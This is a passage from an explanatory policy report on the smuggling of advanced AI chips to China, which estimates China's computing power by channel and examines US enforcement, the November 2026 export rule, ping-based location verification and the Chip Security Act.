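On the middle estimate, smuggling increased the computing power inside China by about 55 percent, but raised China's share of the world's stock only from 6 to 9 percent. Smuggled chips would make up most of China's computing power, and so meet the share test of defeat, only if the smuggled total was above 1.2 million, near the top of Epoch's range.

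Without smuggled chips, some buyers would have ordered more chips from Huawei or rented more abroad. The first row does not account for this, so smuggling probably added less than the table implies.

### What enforcement against smuggling would leave untouched

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts rented chips and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

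| Channel | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

If these estimates are right, stopping all smuggling would have cut the computing power available to Chinese companies by about 16 percent. The smuggling estimate is sensitive to new evidence, though. News of the Super Micro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

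A companion article for ChinaTalk also estimated 2.8 million, based on the demand for Chinese AI services. The match lends only limited support to the figure because it depends on an assumed rate of use. The article calculated that China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that companies use only 20 percent of their capacity. At 40 percent, the estimate would have been 1.4 million.

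**Lawful imports.** About 1.5 million H20s account for nearly half of ChinaTalk's lawful total, which excludes the H200. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Chinese companies sought 3.4 million advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). These are approvals rather than deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries in the U.S. records are labeled "Approved, not shipped".

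By early November 2026 several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Roughly 600,000 more were still waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so by approving those imports Chinese officials could add nearly as much computing power as smugglers may have added in the two years through 2025, based on Epoch's middle estimate.

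**Chinese-made chips.** Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents. Many of its chips are only partly Chinese, because their dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, came from TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei reportedly obtained the dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that placed the orders. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

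Grunewald and Fist cite estimates that TSMC made 2 to 3 million of these dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail during packaging, so the dies were enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million finished chips. Each chip is equivalent to about 0.77 H100s, so the total is 580,000 to 860,000 H100-equivalents, comparable to Epoch's middle estimate for smuggling. Counting servers in Malaysia could not have caught this, because the deception was in the orders placed with TSMC.

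Without TSMC, Huawei has to rely on less advanced Chinese factories. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI concludes that China will not close the gap with Nvidia this decade even if Huawei meets its own schedule.

Remote access is the largest of ChinaTalk's channels and the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents, based on reported deals, and an upper bound of 9 million, based on all the capacity that cloud companies could rent out. King thinks the true figure is near the low end.

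The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. That is about 37,500 H100-equivalents, more than the total allegedly smuggled outside the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. Since November 2026, some rentals like this have needed a US licence.

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips abroad for large training runs, because signals take time to travel. But the distance to China matters little, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one data center.

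### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's best-known models, V3 and R1, are poor evidence of smuggling, although people who think the controls have failed often point to the company. DeepSeek developed both models on H800s, which were legal to import when it bought them. According to its technical report, it trained V3 on 2,048 of them.

The allegations against DeepSeek concern H100 and Blackwell chips. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwells, which smugglers had first installed in data centers abroad and then taken apart. Nvidia called this far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence of it. In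 February 2026 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwells inside China.

These allegations fit the smuggling methods described in court cases, and officials may have intelligence that they can't publish. But the allegations rest on unnamed sources and are much weaker evidence than the guilty pleas in other cases.

Traces of Nvidia hardware in a Chinese AI model don't show whether the chips were smuggled. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) describes an analysis that found such traces in the published weights (the internal numbers) of six Chinese models, but companies could have rented those chips in Malaysia or bought them before the rules changed. DeepSeek has also had a lawful source since July 2026, when Chinese officials reportedly told it that it could get permission to buy some H200s. Blackwells in a DeepSeek data center in China would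 be strong evidence of smuggling, because Washington has not allowed their sale there.

### Whether the leak makes the controls pointless

Despite smuggling, Chinese companies still seem to lack the computing power they want. In six months they applied for licences for 3.4 million chips, about five times Epoch's middle estimate for two years of smuggling. Some applicants may have asked for more than they needed, expecting a partial approval, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on tours of several leading Chinese AI companies, also concluded that a shortage of computing power was holding them back. On this evidence, smuggling has not made the controls pointless. Together with Beijing's own import limits, they have left China with much less computing power than it would have in a free market.

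Defenders of the controls also argue that smuggled chips are expensive, slow to arrive and hard to maintain. In 2024, however, Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than lawful ones did in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch has since put resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge. By the end of October 2026, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Servers with Blackwells cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices suggest that chips have become scarce, though Beijing's import limits may explain as much of the increase as American enforcement does.

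Maintenance is harder to judge. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, but nobody outside China knows how well other engineers can repair one. Smugglers sell many chips in small lots, but the order for 2,400 H100s that The Information described was for more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3, and the H100s were slightly better.

The Stanford AI Index 2026, as quoted on the website *US vs China*, put the best Chinese and American models 2.7 percentage points apart, compared with between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. Judged by this gap, export controls appear to have failed.

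But better algorithms probably explain part of the change. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind the leader needs only an eighth of the leader's computing power. Efficiency explains less when the delay is short. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 after little more than four months, in which time the general trend would have cut the requirement by only about 30 percent. Egan also points to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, something that stopping smugglers would not prevent.

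Test scores also don't measure many of the effects of a chip shortage. A laboratory short of chips can match a rival's score but serve fewer users, run fewer experiments or release new models less often. Crawford cites a Reuters report from late November 2026 that the new limits on overseas access could delay some Chinese models and lengthen the time between major updates. Losing rented chips would not set Chinese laboratories back that much if they had plenty of smuggled ones at home.

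## How diversion can be detected and prevented

The US government has no reliable way of knowing where a controlled chip ends up once it leaves the exporter, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The government can check more buyers before the sale or find ways to check on the chips afterwards, and in late 2026 it was moving towards both.

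### What BIS can do now

BIS builds its cases from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, and companies' own admissions of violations. Its officials also conduct end-use checks, visiting buyers abroad to see whether the goods are where they should be. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), thinks that stopping all smuggling is impossible and that the realistic goal is to find and break up the large rings.

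Licensing data helped little on the main smuggling routes, because a sale to a Malaysian or Singaporean company usually involved no licence application. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). They can use a tracker to follow a server through ports and warehouses until someone finds the device.

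The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft dated 12 November that is not law, would provide $414.2 million, $94 million of which BIS could carry over into later years. Either sum would have to cover licensing as well as enforcement, so neither is comparable with the $122 million the government spent on enforcing export controls in 2025.

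People disagree about whether BIS mainly lacks money or political backing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes the problem to a lack of money, and describes a crackdown as almost impossible with the bureau's resources. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also blame outdated technology, and think that even $450 million would not be enough for BIS.

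But the government didn't need a bigger budget to require a licence for exports to Malaysia, and it decided to do so 18 months after it dropped the Diffusion Rule. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in 2025 the White House also backed Nvidia's successful effort to keep another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, out of the annual defence bill.

The Commerce Department has become stricter since then. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* describes rising penalties but also a slowdown in training and outreach. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also finds that the department is engaging less with industry. BIS could therefore receive fewer of the tips and voluntary admissions it depends on. Until November 2026, a lack of political will probably constrained BIS more than a lack of money did. Money may matter more now because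 BIS has many more licence applications to judge.

### The November 2026 rule

The new applications come from an interim final rule (one that takes effect before public comment) that came into force on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two changes relevant to diversion.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in the US, but the exporter must still report the transaction. The requirement closes part of the gap that the Diffusion Rule was meant to address, but smugglers can move to countries the new rule doesn't name or lie on the application. US-headquartered companies can also be dishonest, as Hao Global's guilty plea in Texas showed.

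The other change concerns remote access. A company now needs a licence to supply controlled chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at a combined score of 12 million for all the chips involved, using the performance measure by which it classifies chips. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The Tencent deal in Japan, at 37,500 H100-equivalents, was roughly 50 times that limit.

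The rule counts linked data centers together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between sites. It also covers chips that a data center bought for other customers and later turns over to Chinese ones. Data centers that already provided this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". But the control depends on what the supplier knows, which a front company will try to limit.

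The rule also burdens honest buyers. In an interview reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, worried about "vilifying an entire region." His Malaysian customers had already passed background checks and now faced more paperwork, but he was willing to accept it if it helped chips reach the right people.

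### How a ping can locate a chip

A licence tells BIS where a buyer promises to keep its chips. Ping-based location verification is a way of testing that promise later, using the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key and records which key belongs to which chip.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
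3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which proves that the reply came from something holding that chip's key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
5. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the signal takes *t* milliseconds to go out and back, the chip can be at most 200 × *t* ÷ 2 km from the landmark. For a landmark in Singapore and a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the limit is 1,000 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. The chip is probably much closer than the limit, since cables take detours and signing takes time.

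A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate. A chip in Singapore may take 40 milliseconds to reply because the network is congested or because its owner has added a delay.

Smugglers can delay a signal, but they cannot make it travel faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre lines could make a chip look closer than it is. That would work against a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not against one that calculates the maximum distance from the speed of light. Even if the whole route ran through air, where light covers about 300 km per millisecond, a 10-millisecond round trip would put the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore.

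The main risks to location verification are a stolen key, which would let a computer in Singapore answer in place of a chip in Shenzhen, and a hacked landmark server, which could report whatever response time the hacker chose.

CSET puts the timing method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but the margin is smaller near China's border. Hanoi is under 150 km from China, so a landmark server there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to show that a chip is outside China. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS acknowledges that GPS is more precise but prefers timing because GPS signals are easier to fake.

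The technique is cheap by the chip industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the chip's built-in software) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Engineers have already built a rough version for the H100.

Location verification is weakest during shipping. A chip can't respond to a location check while it is off, so a smuggler can divert it before anyone has switched it on. BIS would then know only that the chip had never checked in. It might be in China, or it might still be in a box, as Huang told senators Megaspeed's servers were. A deadline for the first check-in would make a missing one more suspicious.

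### Choosing between methods

CSET compared pings with physical inspections, video inspections, inventory software and mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends a chip to an inspector. It classed pings as a type of geolocation, along with GPS and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to. It asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

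The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of physical inspections and pings and how many diverted chips each would be expected to find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This ranking is unlikely to depend on one particular choice of numbers, but the scenarios are all variations on one model, which nobody has yet tested against smugglers who adapt. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations and that inspections remain a useful supplement, especially for following up a lead. He also could not say how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

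Avellar and Grunewald, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describe ten checks that the government or companies could introduce within about a year, including checks on who the buyer is and what it does with the chips. Their ratings of these checks are based on judgement rather than measured detection rates.

| Check | What it involves | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
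| Export documents | Tracing a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Low |
| On-site inspection | Visiting a data center and comparing serial numbers with records | High |
| Remote video inspection | Watching the racks over a secure live feed from fixed cameras | Medium |
| Video walkthrough | Telling staff where to point a camera, without warning | Medium |
| Random return requests | Recalling chosen chips to a US embassy or similar office | High |
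| Ping-based verification | Timing a signed reply | High |
| Enhanced customer checks | Searching company records for hidden owners | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Having an outsider confirm that exporters did them properly | Medium |
| Line-of-business checks | Comparing the declared use with the buyer's actual business | Low |
| Cloud capacity audits | Checking how much computing power a cloud company gives its customers | Medium |

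The two studies disagree about sending chips in for inspection. Under the IAPS scheme, BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips. The burden would be small, because data centers already replace faulty chips. One US supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of its A100s and H100s each year.

Because BIS chooses the chips at random, it can detect diversion with few requests. If a front data center has diverted half its chips, the chance that it still has all ten requested chips is about one in a thousand. If it has diverted a tenth, BIS would need about 44 requests to have a 99 percent chance of picking a missing chip, however large the data center is. But an owner could fly a requested chip from Shenzhen to Singapore within the deadline, or put its serial number on another chip. CSET's doubts about security therefore seem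 justified, unless BIS also checks each chip's secret key and requests so many chips at once that rushing them back would be difficult.

On-site inspections have a similar weakness, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment suggest. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether machines actually run, look for tampered labels and verify the identity of the people who meet them. They also note that inspectors need a list of the chips that should be there, which BIS does not generally have. Its records cover shipments but don't show what a data center currently holds. A central chip registry, similar to part of the scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would fill that gap.

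Even perfect inspections of declared sites can miss a hidden one. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on the facilities they knew about and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want BIS to combine methods, using pings as the routine check and video or a visit when something looks wrong. They propose that private auditors accredited by BIS do much of this work.

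Better checks on customers could prevent some diversion before the chips are sold. Nvidia and server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips. But they may not legally stay deliberately ignorant, and must ask questions when there are warning signs, such as an order out of proportion to the buyer's needs. The Thai company's orders in the Super Micro case look like such a sign.

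### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of these checks. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These might include regular location checks through a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

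The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger without legal training, quotes the text. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Commerce could accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" instead of location checks.

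Rehman objects that periodic visits may be predictable, giving owners time to move or replace equipment. She also thinks a one-year deadline is too long. The 2025 bill had shorter deadlines, and she assumes, without citing evidence, that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened them. The choice of mechanism probably matters more than the deadline. Commerce could comply with the law by relying on inventory software, which CSET judges not secure enough, and still learn little about determined smugglers.

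A main point of dispute is whether tracking is practical. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque data centers. But in November 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a supporter of the bill, that its tracking requirements were technically doable. Newsroom America relayed the story and noted that the industry had opposed the bill. A second-hand account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's development of its own location software also suggests that tracking is feasible.

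In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objection. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also address remote access. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

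*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the measures needed to join the package. As of 4 December Congress had not released the final text, which was expected within days. If the one-year deadline survives and the bill becomes law in December, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

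### Reporting a location or disabling a chip

Location checks would not stop a smuggled chip from working. Its new owner could disconnect it from the internet and run it in Shenzhen for years. Preventing that would take a separate mechanism that disables the chip.

In January 2024, researchers at the Center for a New American Security proposed a security module that would let a chip run only with approved firmware and a valid operating licence, which the owner would have to renew. The same month, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, considered a similar licence that would work without an internet connection. They also described a "fixed set", in which a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a chosen group of other chips. A buyer could still use smuggled chips from different sources, but could not easily join them into a large cluster for training.

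These designs could be more effective against smuggling than a ping, but they could also do more damage if they failed. A fault or a stolen signing key might shut down computers in hospitals or banks as well as those held by smugglers. The designs also give whoever issues the licences power over every lawful customer.

In 2025 the public argument often confused the two kinds of mechanism. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* reported that the White House was considering location tracking in software or in the chips themselves. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor, and the regulator published no evidence of one.

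On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that a hidden way in for one government would eventually let hackers in too. This is a strong objection to secret access and remote shutdown, but a weaker one to pings, because a landmark needs only a signature and the time. It doesn't read the customer's data or command the chip to stop. Any new firmware can still contain mistakes, so outside experts would need to examine it. Reber accepted software that customers choose to run and control.

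Nvidia took that route a few months later. It announced optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets data-center operators monitor their chips and can estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would make the tool compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, but gave no start date. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, which undercuts the claim that large-scale tracking is infeasible, though the operators of these chips chose to cooperate.

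Smugglers will not comply with Nvidia's new condition of sale. Nvidia can enforce it only by refusing to supply a customer, and Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia refused to supply it. A legal requirement covering every exported chip would be harder to avoid than one company's terms of sale.

Tracking could also reduce sales if foreign customers come to distrust American chips. China's summons gave them a reason to, and gave Beijing an argument for buying from Huawei. Supporters of location checks answer that the alternative is broader licensing, which drives away honest customers as well. This reply gets some support from Rudometkin, who told Martin that his company would readily adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

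Location data cannot show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases. BIS would need the customer checks and cloud audits on the IAPS list to tell them apart.
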